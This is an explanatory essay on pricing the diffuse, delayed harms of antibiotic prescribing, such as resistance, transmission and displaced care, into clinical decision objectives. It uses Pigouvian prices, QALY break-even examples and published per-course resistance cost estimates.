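# Pricing diffuse and delayed harms to others into individual clinical decisions

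## Harms that fall on other patients, and the idea of charging for them

A treatment decision can cause external harms, which are harms to people other than the patient treated. Economists call such effects negative externalities. For example, an antibiotic that cures one person's infection also favors bacteria it cannot kill, and some of those bacteria go on to infect somebody else, perhaps years later and in another town. Pricing external harms means putting a number on them and subtracting it from a treatment's expected benefit whenever a doctor, or a computer program advising one, compares treatments. The subtraction is simple, but the right number is hard to find. If it is far too low, it won't change any decisions, and if it is far too high, patients will miss treatment they need.

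An example with invented numbers shows how the problem arises. A patient comes to a clinic with a suspected urinary infection. The laboratory will take several days to grow the bacteria from a urine sample and find out which drugs kill them, but the patient needs treatment today. The doctor therefore starts treatment before the results arrive, which is called empirical treatment. Two drugs are available. The narrow-spectrum drug acts against few kinds of bacteria and has 80% coverage, meaning a probability of 0.80 that it is active against the microbe causing this infection. The broad-spectrum drug acts against many kinds and has 92% coverage.

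A decision system's clinical objective is the quantity it is designed to maximise when it recommends a treatment for one patient. If the objective includes only that patient's chance of getting a drug that works, the broad drug scores 12 points higher than the narrow one. The broad drug will also score higher for each later patient, because nothing in the objective counts in the narrow drug's favour.

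Real data show a similar pattern. Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020) trained treatment rules on urine specimens from women at two Boston hospitals in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*. In the specimens from 2014 to 2016, 19.6% of infections were resistant to one narrow drug, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and 6.4% to a broad one, ciprofloxacin. Resistance to nitrofurantoin, the other narrow drug, was 11.0%, so the gap depends a good deal on which narrow drug the clinic stocks. An earlier algorithm that chose the drug with the lowest predicted resistance recommended broad drugs almost exclusively, while doctors had given them to 33.6% of the same patients.

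Cure rates rise by less than coverage does, because some people recover on the wrong drug and some fail to recover on the right one. *Urinary tract infections*, a cohort study of Finnish adults, provides a rough conversion. Among patients whose bacteria lacked a family of antibiotic-destroying enzymes, 87.3% recovered on a drug that matched the laboratory result and 33.3% on one that did not. At those rates, 12 extra percentage points of coverage would raise the cure rate by about 6.5 points. The 33.3% figure is based on five recoveries among fifteen people, so this estimate is only a guide to the order of magnitude.

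### Resistance, transmission and displaced care

Antibiotic resistance is the harm that makes the urinary case difficult. When an antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria, resistant ones survive and multiply, and a broad-spectrum drug has this effect on more kinds of bacteria at once. McDonnell, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *The Economics of Antibiotic Resistance*, treat the world's working antibiotics as a common pool, like a fishery, because everyone draws on it and nobody gains by holding back alone. In their account, every use of an antibiotic does some harm to others, but inappropriate use does much more. They estimate that resistance directly causes 1.27 million deaths a year and contributes to a further 3.7 million. In surveillance data that the World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) collected from over 100 countries, one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023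 was resistant to antibiotics.

Treatment also changes how far the infection itself spreads. A drug that works quickly benefits other people by shortening the time in which the patient can infect them, while a drug that fails leaves the patient infectious for longer. Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. As McDonnell and colleagues note, a pathogen whose number stays below one eventually dies out, so a small change in each patient's infectiousness can have a large effect on the total number of infections. The term for this effect is close to zero in the urinary case, because bladder infections seldom pass directly from one person to another, but it might be the largest term for tuberculosis.

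Displaced care is the harm to other patients when treating one patient uses up money, beds and staff time. If a hospital admits the patient for two nights of intravenous antibiotics, nobody else can use that bed for those nights, and the hospital cannot spend the money for the drug on another treatment. The person who goes without will probably never learn why. Pills for a urinary infection displace very little care because they are inexpensive. A complete course of antibiotics cost about 15 US dollars in Denmark when Ribers and Ullrich (2019), in *Battling Antibiotic Resistance*, studied prescribing there. An admission, or a new drug at a thousand times the price, displaces much more.

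These harms are diffuse, with many people each bearing a tiny share, and they are often delayed. Resistant bacteria may reach another patient within months, or their descendants may do so decades later, though an operation can be displaced as soon as tomorrow. When a drug causes an ordinary side effect, such as a rash, in the patient who takes it, the doctor sees it and takes account of it in the next prescription. But a doctor who prescribes the broad drug a thousand times will never meet an identifiable person whom one of those prescriptions harmed, and so cannot learn the size of the harm from experience. McDonnell and colleagues think it understandable that clinicians who lack information put the patient in front of them ahead of future patients.

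### Pigou's remedy

The economist Arthur Pigou described the general problem a century ago in *The Economics of Welfare*. One person, while providing a paid service to a second, incidentally harms others, who cannot enforce compensation. His examples include a game preserve whose rabbits spread onto a neighbour's fields, and motor cars that wear out public roads. The doctor, the patient and the stranger with a resistant infection fit this pattern well. Pigou saw that the first two parties cannot fix such a harm by changing the terms between them, because it falls on someone else. The State can intervene with a tax or by limiting quantities directly, as when a town restricts how much can be built in an area.

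Economists have since defined the tax precisely as a Pigouvian price, a charge equal to the extra harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. Anyone who faces that charge will go ahead only when their gain exceeds the loss to everybody else, which is the result an impartial observer would want. The charge has to match the marginal damage, the harm added by one more decision, which can be very different from the average harm per decision.

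Pigou himself may have doubted that politicians could get the calculations right, as Knowledge Problem's *Pigou As Public Choice Economist, Not a Pigouvian* interprets him.

An actual tax on antibiotics could also deter the wrong patients. McDonnell and colleagues point out that the world both overuses and underuses these drugs, and that what people will pay is a poor guide to how much good a course will do. A tax could stop a poor patient with pneumonia from getting antibiotics without deterring a rich one with a cold. Counting the harm to others in the clinical objective avoids this problem, because no money changes hands and one person's health is weighed against another's. It does not supply the missing information about how large the harm is.

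In its general form the rule is to choose the option

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\Big[\,B(a)-\sum_{k} w_k\,e_k(a)\Big].$$

Here *a* is any treatment option, including no treatment, and *a*\* is the option that scores best. *B(a)* is the expected benefit to the patient, net of side effects. Each *k* is a kind of external harm: resistance, transmission or displaced care. *e_k(a)* is the amount of harm *k* that option *a* is expected to cause, measured in suitable units such as resistant infections in other people or bed-days. It can be negative, as when a cure prevents onward infection. *w_k* is the penalty weight, the amount subtracted from the clinical objective for each unit of harm *k*.

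The subtraction only makes sense if everything is measured in the same unit. Health economists generally use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health or its equivalent. For example, two years in a condition that people rate as half as good as full health make one QALY.

Harm to other patients can change the choice of drug in the urinary infection example, which still uses invented values. If a patient who does not recover on the first drug loses 0.02 QALYs, about a week of full health, the broad drug's 6.5-percentage-point advantage in cure rate is worth 0.065 × 0.02 = 0.0013 QALYs, or roughly eleven hours. If each resistant infection in another person causes a loss of 0.1 QALYs, and one broad course causes 0.02 more of these infections than one narrow course, the extra penalty on the broad drug is 0.002 QALYs and the narrow drug is better. If the broad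 course causes only 0.01 more infections, the penalty falls to 0.001 QALYs and the broad drug is better. The break-even price, the size of external harm at which the best option changes, is therefore 0.0013 QALYs. The penalty counts only the difference between the two drugs, since the narrow one causes some resistance too.

### Weights, caps and shadow prices

A penalty weight sets how much each unit of harm counts against a decision, without limiting the total harm. A cap instead limits total use of a treatment or resource, and the system does the best it can for patients within that limit. Boominathan and colleagues built methods of both kinds. One selected the treatment rule that most often chose a working drug while keeping average use of broad-spectrum drugs under a set limit. The others gave a rule credit for choosing a working drug and separate credit for avoiding a broad-spectrum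 one, and varied the balance between the two.

Every cap or budget has a shadow price, which is the health that would be gained by loosening it by one unit. Imagine a clinic with 100 urinary patients a month and a cap of 30 broad courses. The software ranks the patients by how much the broad drug would help them and gives it to the first thirty. If the thirty-first would have gained 0.0015 QALYs, that is the cap's shadow price. A clinic that dropped the cap and charged slightly more than 0.0015 QALYs per broad course would give the broad drug to the same thirty patients. The patient in the running case, who stands to gain 0.0013 QALYs, would get the narrow drug under either scheme.

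The fixed charge and the cap lead to different prescribing when circumstances change. If resistance to the narrow drug rises, for example, many more patients stand to gain from the broad one. Broad prescribing then increases under the fixed charge, but under the cap it stays at thirty courses and the shadow price rises, so the clinic denies the broad drug to patients with more and more to gain from it. A cap therefore suits a manager who knows how much total use is safe, and a fixed charge suits one who knows how much each course harms others, but often the manager knows neither. The shadow price measures how much the clinic's own patients would benefit from one more course, though it is easily mistaken for a measure of the harm to outsiders. The two are equal only if the cap was set at the right level.

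### What changes when software applies the weight

Doctors already weigh their patients' interests against everyone else's, but they do so differently from one another and mostly without stating a number. Ribers and Ullrich examined 95,594 first consultations for suspected urinary infection in and around Copenhagen and found that antibiotic prescribing varied widely. Before the test result was known, about 8.4% of physicians prescribed to more than 40% of the patients who turned out to have a bacterial infection and to more than 40% of those who turned out not to. Ribers and Ullrich attribute much of the variation to skill and the use of diagnostic tests rather than to attitudes to resistance, so it is hard to infer from doctors' prescriptions how they weigh resistance against their patients' interests.

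Differences in how much weight doctors give to resistance are unfair to patients, but if one doctor worries too much about it and another too little, their errors partly offset each other. A program that applies one weight to everybody repeats any error in that weight at every consultation, in the same direction. Ribers and Ullrich deliberately made their rule uniform, letting it depend only on the predicted risk of bacterial infection, so that the algorithm would not give a patient a prescription at one practice and refuse one at another.

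Small changes in the weight can change which drug a patient gets. Boominathan and colleagues used a reward that gives a share ω of the credit to choosing a working drug and the remaining 1 − ω to avoiding a broad one. The broad drug wins when its extra coverage exceeds (1 − ω)/ω. In different parts of their paper, they report rules trained at ω = 0.88, which requires a gain of 13.6 points, and at ω = 0.92, which requires 8.7. With a gain of 12 points, the patient in the running example gets the narrow drug at 0.88 and the broad drug at 0.92. The same is true of every other patient with the same two coverages, wherever the hospital has installed the software.

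Using a uniform weight also means assuming that illness is equally bad for every patient. Ribers and Ullrich made this assumption but were concerned about it because pregnant women, for whom a urinary infection is more dangerous, made up 28% of their evaluation sample. When they reran the analysis leaving doctors' decisions for pregnant women unchanged, the achievable cut in prescribing shrank only from 7.42% to 6.81%. This is reassuring about their result but does not show that the assumption would be harmless elsewhere.

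### Four difficulties

One course of broad-spectrum antibiotics, among the many millions that doctors prescribe, adds almost nothing to any one person's risk. A doctor may reasonably ask why an effect too small for anyone to notice should count against the patient being treated. If it should not, the whole sum over *k* drops out of the decision.

Even if harm to other patients should count, its size may be unknown. In the urinary case, the recommendation changes at a harm of 0.0013 QALYs per course, so an estimate that could lie anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.01 doesn't settle the choice. TREAT, an advice system that charged each antibiotic for future resistance, had to assign that harm a number. Ribers and Ullrich avoided this by looking for changes that would be improvements whatever weight the harm was given, namely fewer prescriptions with no fewer bacterial infections treated. Once those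 changes run out, someone has to set a value for the harm.

The same harm can also be counted twice. Treatment can make the patient's own next infection resistant, and *Minimizing treatment-induced emergence of antibiotic resistance in bacterial infections* describes a model that predicts this risk for each patient and each antibiotic. This harm falls on the person treated, so it belongs in *B(a)*. If the estimate of resistance in the community also includes those infections, they are counted against the broad drug again under *w_k*. Similarly, when a resistant infection keeps a stranger in hospital for a week, the lost bed-days could be counted under resistance, displaced care, or both.

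The last difficulty is that a penalty can be large enough to outweigh the patient's benefit. Suppose that the narrow and broad drugs again have coverages of 80% and 92%, but a second patient's infection has reached the blood, and a wrong first drug adds ten percentage points to the risk of death. The broad drug now prevents 1.2 deaths per hundred such patients. If each death prevented saves twenty healthy years, the broad drug is worth 0.24 QALYs per patient, more than 180 times what it was worth in the bladder infection. A charge of 0.002 QALYs would still leave this patient with the broad drug, which is the right choice. A charge set in points of coverage, like the one at ω = 0.88, would recommend the narrow drug, because it requires a 13.6-point advantage for every patient and the broad drug's advantage is only 12 points. Boominathan and colleagues applied their charge only to uncomplicated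 infections.

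## Antibiotic resistance: from national damage to a price per course

In the urinary infection example, the right drug depended on whether a broad-spectrum course takes more or less than 0.0013 QALYs from other people. Nobody can trace the harm from a single prescription, so economists start with what resistant infections cost a whole country in a year. They decide how much of that cost to attribute to antibiotic use, then divide it by the amount of antibiotics people took. This gives a price per pill or per course, which a decision system could use as a penalty weight. Published prices for an ordinary course range from less than a dollar to more than a hundred.

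### Five bacteria in two countries

Shrestha and colleagues (2018) calculated prices for eight classes of antibiotic in Thailand and the United States. The calculation covers five bacteria, each resistant to one important drug or drug family. The most important for the American prices is oxacillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*, usually called MRSA. Other economists have since used these figures. For example, *Cost-effectiveness of biofire assay for respiratory infection testing* (Oppong, Gill and Roy, 2026) uses them to assess whether a rapid test for people with chronic lung disease is worth its cost.

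For each bacterium, Shrestha and colleagues added the direct cost of the extra medical care that a resistant infection needs compared with a susceptible one to the indirect cost of the production a country loses when a patient dies. They assumed that each death removes ten productive years, valued each year at the country's GDP per person, and discounted the later years slightly. In the United States, they counted 80,461 MRSA infections a year at an extra $1,415 each, or $114 million in direct costs, and 11,285 deaths, or $5.9 billion in lost production.

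They then needed the share of this cost due to human antibiotic use. Using data from 44 countries, they calculated the correlation coefficient between resistance in each bacterium and consumption of the antibiotics thought to drive it. This coefficient is 1 when two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no straight-line relation. It was 0.37 for MRSA and ranged from 0.27 for *E. coli*, the usual cause of urinary infections, to 0.52 for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Multiplying the American cost of MRSA by 0.37 gives $2.2 billion.

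The last step is a division. Americans took about 4.8 billion standard units a year of the drug classes blamed for MRSA, where a standard unit is a single dose such as one tablet, capsule or ampoule. That makes $0.46 per unit. A drug class that drives resistance in several bacteria carries the sum of their costs:

$$c_d=\sum_{p}\frac{r_p\,(DC_p+IC_p)}{Q_p}.$$

Here *c_d* is the cost per unit of drug class *d*, and the sum runs over the bacteria *p* in which that class drives resistance. *DC_p* and *IC_p* are the direct and indirect costs, *r_p* is the correlation coefficient, and *Q_p* is the number of units consumed of all the classes blamed for resistance in *p*. For a class blamed for resistance in all five bacteria, the American total is $0.62 per unit. A week's course of three capsules a day is 21 units, so it would cost other people about $13.

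The published prices per course use the number of units in a standard adult course of each drug, which varies a good deal:

| Drug class | Thailand, per unit | Thailand, per course | US, per unit | US, per course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinolones | $0.7 | $19.5 | $0.6 | $17.4 |
| Cephalosporins | $0.7 | $9.7 | $0.6 | $8.7 |
| Broad-spectrum penicillins | $0.7 | $10.4 | $0.6 | $9.3 |
| Narrow-spectrum penicillins | $0.1 | $2.8 | $0.5 | $18.6 |
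| Carbapenems | $0.6 | $12.8 | $0.1 | $2.7 |
| Glycopeptides | $0.6 | $35.1 | $0.2 | $8.7 |
| Aminoglycosides | $0.6 | $12.5 | $0.2 | $3.1 |
| Macrolides | $0.1 | $0.3 | $0.6 | $1.7 |

Some of these prices would encourage poor prescribing. In the United States, a course of narrow-spectrum penicillin carries twice the charge of a broad-spectrum one, mainly because it contains about forty units instead of fifteen. Carbapenems, which doctors try to save for infections that other drugs cannot treat, carry one of the lowest charges. This is because MRSA makes up 77% of the American total, and Shrestha and colleagues did not attribute it to carbapenems. As they acknowledge, the method prices the resistance a country has now, so it leaves out the effects of resistance to last-line drugs spreading. Software that used the American charges as its penalty weights would shift patients from narrow-spectrum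 penicillins to broad-spectrum ones.

The similar dollar figures for quinolones also obscure a large difference in deaths per course between the two countries. The method values a lost year at $5,907 in Thailand and $57,466 in the United States, so a Thai death adds about a tenth as much to the price. Dividing deaths by consumption, with the same correlation coefficients, removes this effect and gives about one death per 41,000 courses of 21 units in the United States and one per 4,100 in Thailand. Assuming ten healthy years lost per death, the harm is 0.00024 QALYs per American course and 0.0024 per Thai course. The break-even harm is 0.0013 QALYs. Even if the narrow drug caused no resistance, the American figure would still favor the broad drug for the urinary patient, while the Thai figure could favor the narrow one.

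### Four costs that add up to $13

Michaelidis, Fine and colleagues (2016), in *The hidden societal cost of antibiotic resistance per antibiotic prescribed*, also arrived at $13 for an average outpatient prescription in the United States. Their four estimation methods each cover a different part of this total, so they cannot check one another. Hospital stays for resistant infections contribute $9 per prescription, more expensive drugs $2 for outpatients and $1 for inpatients, and stewardship, the supervision of antibiotic use by hospital pharmacists and physicians, $1. When the researchers varied their assumptions, the total ranged from $3 to $95.

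The hospital component starts from $41 billion a year, an estimate of what resistant infections cost compared with no infection at all. It extrapolates the costs of one Chicago teaching hospital to the whole country. Michaelidis and colleagues attributed 35% of this to resistance and the rest to the infection itself. People take only 20% of American antibiotics by weight, with animals receiving the rest, and 80% of human use takes place outside hospital. In millions of dollars and millions of prescriptions, the calculation is

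$$\frac{41{,}000\times0.35\times0.20\times0.80}{263}\approx 8.7.$$

The price depends heavily on the 20% in this formula. To get that figure, Michaelidis and colleagues assumed, for lack of data, that a kilogram of antibiotic fed to chickens causes as many resistant infections in people as a kilogram that people take. If human use does three times as much harm per kilogram, the human share rises from 20% to 43% and the hospital component rises to almost $19.

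The top of the range, $95, depends less on biology. Second-line drugs for outpatients account for $47 of it, because Michaelidis and colleagues let pharmacy prices vary widely, from $4 to $200 for a quinolone, for example. Better data on American pharmacy prices could lower the upper limit considerably, even without new evidence about bacteria.

### Why two estimates of $13 do not confirm each other

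The two American figures match almost exactly, though they measure different things. Nearly all of the $13 calculated by Shrestha and colleagues is production lost through deaths, and medical care accounts for about 31 cents. Michaelidis and colleagues counted hospital stays, drugs and staff, with no separate term for deaths. The one item both groups estimated is the extra cost of treating resistant infections in the United States. Shrestha and colleagues put it at $184 million a year, and Michaelidis and colleagues put it at $14 billion, nearly eighty times as much. The estimates differ partly because Shrestha and colleagues counted about 130,000 infections with five bacteria, whereas Michaelidis and colleagues mention more than two million resistant infections a year.

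So the match is largely a coincidence. It would make more sense to add the figures, for a total of about $25, since one covers mostly deaths and the other mostly bills. The total might count some losses twice, because Michaelidis and colleagues call the Chicago figure a societal cost, which could include more than hospital bills.

Recent sources also give different national totals. *Estimating Economic Costs Associated with Treating Antimicrobial-Resistant Infections in Humans in Malawi* cites a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimate of $55 billion a year, of which $20 billion is health care and the rest lost productivity. *The Global Epidemiology of Antimicrobial Resistance* gives just over $4.6 billion a year for American health care. Dividing these amounts among prescriptions as Michaelidis and colleagues did, with the same allowances for animals and hospitals, gives about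 $3 per prescription for the $4.6 billion, $12 for the $20 billion and $33 for the $55 billion.

Oppong and colleagues obtained a far higher price by starting from a forecast. The O'Neill review of 2014 projected that resistance would cost the world $100 trillion in output over 35 years, or roughly $2.8 trillion a year. Oppong and colleagues divided the annual figure by about 8 billion prescriptions a year and got $357 each, or £286. They multiplied this by 0.37, a figure Shrestha and colleagues had calculated for MRSA, which left £106. For comparison, they also tried prices from Shrestha and colleagues of about £7 for a broad-spectrum course and £15 for a narrow-spectrum one.

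The £106 price uses the correlation coefficient from Shrestha and colleagues, so any error in that coefficient affects both sets of prices. The prices differ mainly because one set is based on today's damage in one country and the other on a forecast for the whole world. Oppong and colleagues say there is no consensus on how to price resistance. The test they were evaluating saved money and improved health at every price they tried, so their conclusion did not depend on which price was right. A system's choice of antibiotic usually would.

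Other estimates fall in between. Elbasha (2003) put the loss from overtreatment at $35 per course of amoxicillin, a common penicillin, in the United States. Kaier and Frank (2010) estimated that each daily dose of a third-generation cephalosporin in a German hospital costs €15 through resistance, which would come to €75 for a five-day course. The designers of the advice system TREAT chose a charge much larger than $13.

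Global figures allow a rough check in units of health. McDonnell and colleagues attribute 1.27 million deaths a year directly to resistance. If each death loses ten healthy years, spreading the total over 8 billion prescriptions gives 0.0016 QALYs per course. Multiplying by the correlation coefficient of 0.37 reduces this to 0.0006. The break-even price of 0.0013 QALYs again lies between the two, so this time the recommendation could depend on whether the coefficient is applied.

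### The next course and the average course

Except in some academic tax models, prices per course of antibiotics start from the average damage per course. A Pigouvian price should equal the marginal damage, which is the damage added by one more course. The two are equal only if total damage is proportional to the number of courses.

The average damage per course can differ widely from the damage done by one more course. Suppose two towns, Alder and Birch, each use 1,000 courses a year, and resistance costs each town $10,000 a year, or $10 per course on average. In Alder, resistant strains are just beginning to take hold, and damage grows with the square of use, so one more course adds $20. In Birch, most of the bacteria that could become resistant already have, and damage grows with the square root of use, so one more course adds only $5. A charge of $10 per course would be half the correct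 amount in Alder and double the correct amount in Birch.

Both towns follow the same formula. If damage *D* is proportional to use *Q* raised to some power β, then

$$D=kQ^{\beta}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{dD}{dQ}=\beta\,\frac{D}{Q},$$

where *k* is a constant. The marginal damage is β times the average. Economists call β an elasticity: the percentage by which damage rises when use rises by 1%. It is 2 in Alder and one half in Birch.

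This formula helps to explain the role of the correlation coefficient in the calculation by Shrestha and colleagues, who used it as the share of the cost that human consumption causes. A correlation coefficient does not measure that share, and a value of 0.37 does not imply that 37% of resistance would disappear if people stopped taking antibiotics. However, they took logarithms of both use and resistance, and the slope of a straight line through such data is an elasticity. It equals the correlation coefficient multiplied by the spread of the resistance figures and divided by the spread of the use figures. If the two spreads are equal, costs are proportional to resistance, and use causes the pattern, then multiplying the average by 0.37 gives the marginal damage. If resistance varied twice as much between countries as use did, on the logarithmic scale, the correct factor would be 0.74 and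 the price would double.

Local data can produce very different elasticities. *Global Fluoroquinolone Resistance Epidemiology and Implictions for Clinical Use*, a review, describes an analysis of 72 general practices in the west of Ireland. In practices that prescribed ciprofloxacin once a month, 3% of *E. coli* from urine were resistant to it, compared with 5.5% in practices that prescribed it ten times a month, which implies an elasticity of about 0.26. The same review describes a health system in Denver that switched its first treatment for urinary infections to levofloxacin, a related drug. Prescriptions rose from 3.1 to 12.7 per 1,000 visits and resistance rose from 1% to 9%, which implies an elasticity of about 1.6.

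If the average cost is $10 per course, the Irish figure would give a charge of $2.60 and the Denver figure would give nearly $16. Neither figure is very reliable. Patients of neighbouring Irish practices infect one another, so resistance varies less between practices than prescribing does, which flattens the slope. In Denver, resistance might have risen over those six years even without the switch, which would make the slope too steep.

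An average cost per prescription can also include costs that a single prescription doesn't change. A hospital will employ the same stewardship pharmacist whether or not a doctor prescribes one more antibiotic, so the dollar for stewardship in the estimate by Michaelidis and colleagues has a marginal value close to zero.

Optimal control, a mathematical method for planning a quantity over time, is meant to find the marginal damage directly. It treats the bacteria that drugs can still kill as a stock and is used to calculate the path of antibiotic use with the greatest total benefit. The right tax on a dose is then the value of the future treatment that the dose uses up. *Antimicrobial resistance as an economic externality* (Jana, 2026) applied a dynamic model to European data and proposed a tax of about $0.775 per dose, with use about 8.6% below its current level. The tax would be $16 on 21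 pills if a dose is one pill, which is close to the American estimates, or $5.40 on a week's treatment if a dose is one day's treatment.

Jana's proposal also relies on spending the tax revenue on diagnostic tests and stewardship. A penalty weight in a clinical objective raises no money, so a hospital that copied the figure into its software would get the change in prescribing without the tests.

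Few other models could supply a marginal price. *Mapping the landscape of mathematical models for antimicrobial resistance*, a review of 36 studies, found only two with an economic component. Jia and Ma (2026), in *Antibiotic resistance, drug prices, and entry*, treat current antibiotic use as raising future costs, but they study competition between drug companies. *Antimicrobial sensitivity*, on taxing antibiotics for animals, suggests the practical shortcut of basing the tax on the cost of developing new drugs. This makes sense if a new drug can fully replace the lost one and somebody will develop it. Otherwise, the cost of replacement could be far above or below the harm to patients.

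### What antibiotic use does to the person treated

All of these prices assume that taking antibiotics causes resistance, and the evidence for that is strongest in the people who take them. *Effect of antibiotic prescribing in primary care on antimicrobial resistance* (Costelloe, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 24 studies of individual patients. In five studies of urinary bacteria, with 14,348 participants, the odds of resistance were 2.5 times as high in people who had taken an antibiotic in the previous two months as in people who had not. For antibiotics taken in the previous twelve months, the ratio was 1.33. About 31% of infections were resistant in people who had not recently taken antibiotics, so these ratios correspond to resistance in roughly 52% and 37% of infections in people who had.

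Patients who received antibiotics may have been sicker or more often in hospital, which could explain part of the difference. Costelloe and colleagues were able to combine results adjusted for such factors for the three months after treatment, and the odds ratio fell only from 2.48 to 2.17. A randomised trial in healthy volunteers avoids the problem because chance decided who took the drug. It found an odds ratio of 12.2 one week after treatment with azithromycin or clarithromycin, 3.6 after two months and 2.2 after six months. This is good evidence that antibiotics cause resistance, at least for these two drugs and throat bacteria.

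But much of this harm falls on the patient who took the drug, so it belongs in *B(a)*. It becomes external only when she passes the bacteria to someone else. A national count of deaths includes both kinds of harm, so a price based on it overstates the harm to others.

The evidence is weakest for MRSA, which accounts for most of the American price. When Costelloe and colleagues combined three studies of MRSA in skin infections, people who had taken antibiotics in the previous year were no more likely to have it, with an odds ratio of 1.04. Most of the $0.62 per unit would have no basis if antibiotics did not increase MRSA, but the margin of error, from 0.47 to 2.29, is wide enough to include a doubling of the odds. A separate study of healthy children also found a very strong link between earlier antibiotics and carrying a type of MRSA in the nose. The three combined studies covered infections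 caught outside hospital, so they do not rule out that antibiotics increase MRSA on hospital wards, where many of the deaths occur.

### What it does to the neighbours

An external price should measure a drug's effect on people who did not take it, and one large Israeli study looked for this effect directly. Low, Neuberger and colleagues (2019), in *Association between urinary community-acquired fluoroquinolone-resistant Escherichia coli and neighbourhood antibiotic consumption*, used the records of adults in 1,733 neighbourhoods to identify about 300,000 urine cultures that grew *E. coli*. They checked whether the bacteria resisted fluoroquinolones, the family of broad-spectrum antibiotics that includes ciprofloxacin, and divided the neighbourhoods into five groups by how much of these drugs residents took.

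Women in the highest-use group had 1.51 times the odds of a resistant result compared with women in the lowest-use group, and the odds rose steadily through the groups in between. The ratio for men was 1.50. An odds ratio of 1.51 would raise a woman's risk from 16.8%, the average in the study, to about 23%. The association remained when Low and colleagues looked only at people who had not taken fluoroquinolones themselves.

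This is evidence of an external harm and a reason not to set the price at zero. It cannot prove causation, because people in high-use neighbourhoods may also travel more, live in more crowded homes or have more relatives in hospital. Low and colleagues adjusted for the known risk factors, but medical records don't capture every difference between neighbourhoods.

Comparing neighbouring districts can also understate the harm. If the residents of two districts mixed so thoroughly that they shared all their bacteria, resistance would be the same in both, even if one district took ten times as many antibiotics. A comparison would find no effect, although every course harmed everybody. Real neighbourhoods mix partly, so some of the damage from a high-use district shows up in the low-use one. The true price would then be higher than a price calculated from the odds ratios.

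### Why countries with similar use have different resistance

In most comparisons between countries and regions, higher antibiotic use goes with more resistance. *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance in bacteria from humans and food‐producing animals*, a European inter-agency report, found that countries using more quinolones had more resistance in *E. coli* from invasive infections in 2019, 2020 and 2021. The odds ratio for 2019, across 29 countries, was 1.55 for each step on the model's scale of consumption. *Fluoroquinolone consumption and Escherichia coli resistance in Japan* (Terahara and Nishiura, 2019) found that both use and resistance were higher in the western prefectures.

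But antibiotic use leaves most of the differences in resistance between countries unexplained. Squaring the correlation coefficients that Shrestha and colleagues found across 44 countries shows that a straight-line relation with use accounts for 7% to 27% of the variation in resistance. For *E. coli*, the margin of error includes no relation at all. *Antibiotic consumption and resistance of gram-negative pathogens (collateral damage)* notes that some countries have high resistance despite fairly low consumption, and lists sanitation, travel, population density and the arrival of successful resistant strains among the possible reasons.

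A course of antibiotics could still do substantial harm even though use and resistance are only weakly correlated across countries. Sanitation could account for most of the difference in resistance between two countries while each extra course still harmed people in both. Poor sanitation may even make each course more harmful, because it lets resistant bacteria spread further. The price per course depends on how much resistance changes when use changes, and that effect can be large despite a weak correlation if other causes of resistance vary widely between countries. The weak correlation is, however, a reason to doubt any single estimate carried from one country to another.

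Doctors also stop prescribing a drug when it starts to fail, so high resistance can lead to low use. This would hide some of the harm in comparisons of countries. Better data can also give much larger correlations. Goossens and colleagues (2005) found a correlation of 0.74 for *E. coli* across 14 European countries, compared with 0.27 in Shrestha and colleagues. Using 0.74 would almost triple the *E. coli* part of the price, though that part is small.

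### What happens when doctors prescribe less

A penalty weight is meant to reduce resistance, which it can do only if resistance falls, or at least rises more slowly, when doctors prescribe less. In individuals, resistance does fall. The odds ratio in the volunteer trial dropped from 12.2 to 2.2 in six months. In another study that Costelloe and colleagues also reviewed, a piece of mobile DNA carrying ampicillin resistance was almost twice as common in children two weeks after a course of amoxicillin as in untreated children, but no more common after twelve weeks.

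Resistance may decline much more slowly in a town than in any one resident, because patients can lose their resistant bacteria and then pick them up again from other people. At the start of *Changes in resistance among coliform bacteraemia*, a study of a Scottish programme to improve prescribing, Hernandez-Santiago, Davey and colleagues (2019) noted that there was good reason to think such programmes change what doctors prescribe but less evidence that they reduce resistant infections. If a community's resistance barely responds to lower use, avoiding one course has little benefit, even if past courses did great damage. How much weight to give later harms depends on both discounting and how fast resistance recedes.

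There are also reasons to expect the published prices to be too low. Shrestha and colleagues assumed that every resistant infection replaces a susceptible one, but MRSA seems to cause infections on top of the susceptible ones. They counted only five bacteria, and in Thailand only infections in hospital. Resistance is also likely to get worse. Researchers project that it will cause 1.91 million deaths a year by 2050, so a course taken today could contribute to more deaths than today's totals imply.

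### The difference between two drugs

A single price for every antibiotic prescription, such as Oppong and colleagues' £106, affects only the decision whether to prescribe an antibiotic at all. It cannot help the doctor choose between a narrow-spectrum and a broad-spectrum drug, because it adds the same amount to the cost of each.

Michaelidis and colleagues are among the few who priced narrow and broad drugs separately. They estimated $17 for a broad-spectrum course and $9 for a narrow one by assuming that the broad course does twice as much harm, an assumption they describe as arbitrary. Shrestha and colleagues' prices depend on which drug classes they held responsible for resistance in which bacteria, and on how many pills a course contains. Clinical studies have not settled how much the drugs differ. Costelloe and colleagues found no consistent difference between antibiotics in how much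 resistance they cause, but most of the comparisons were too small to detect one.

The $8 difference is too small to change the urinary patient's treatment. Oppong and colleagues used a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, which makes the break-even price £26 (0.0013 QALYs). At their exchange rate, $8 is a little over £6, so the broad drug remains the better choice. If the average harm were £106 and the broad and narrow drugs differed in the same proportion, the broad drug would cost other people about £65 more, and the patient should get the narrow one.

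## Whether a contribution too small to notice should count

At $50,000 per QALY, a charge of $13 per course corresponds to 0.00026 QALYs, or a little over two hours of healthy life, shared among strangers. A million such courses add up to a loss of 260 QALYs. A doctor writing one prescription might still wonder whether to count two hours at all, since nobody can predict the patient's own benefit that precisely.

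The predictions are that rough. In the urinary infection example, which uses invented values, each percentage point of coverage is equivalent to about an hour of full health for the patient. An error of ten points in the predicted coverage therefore changes the broad drug's advantage by more than nine hours. The recovery rate on the wrong drug came from only fifteen people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 62%. Across that range, the broad drug's advantage varies from 5 to 16 hours.

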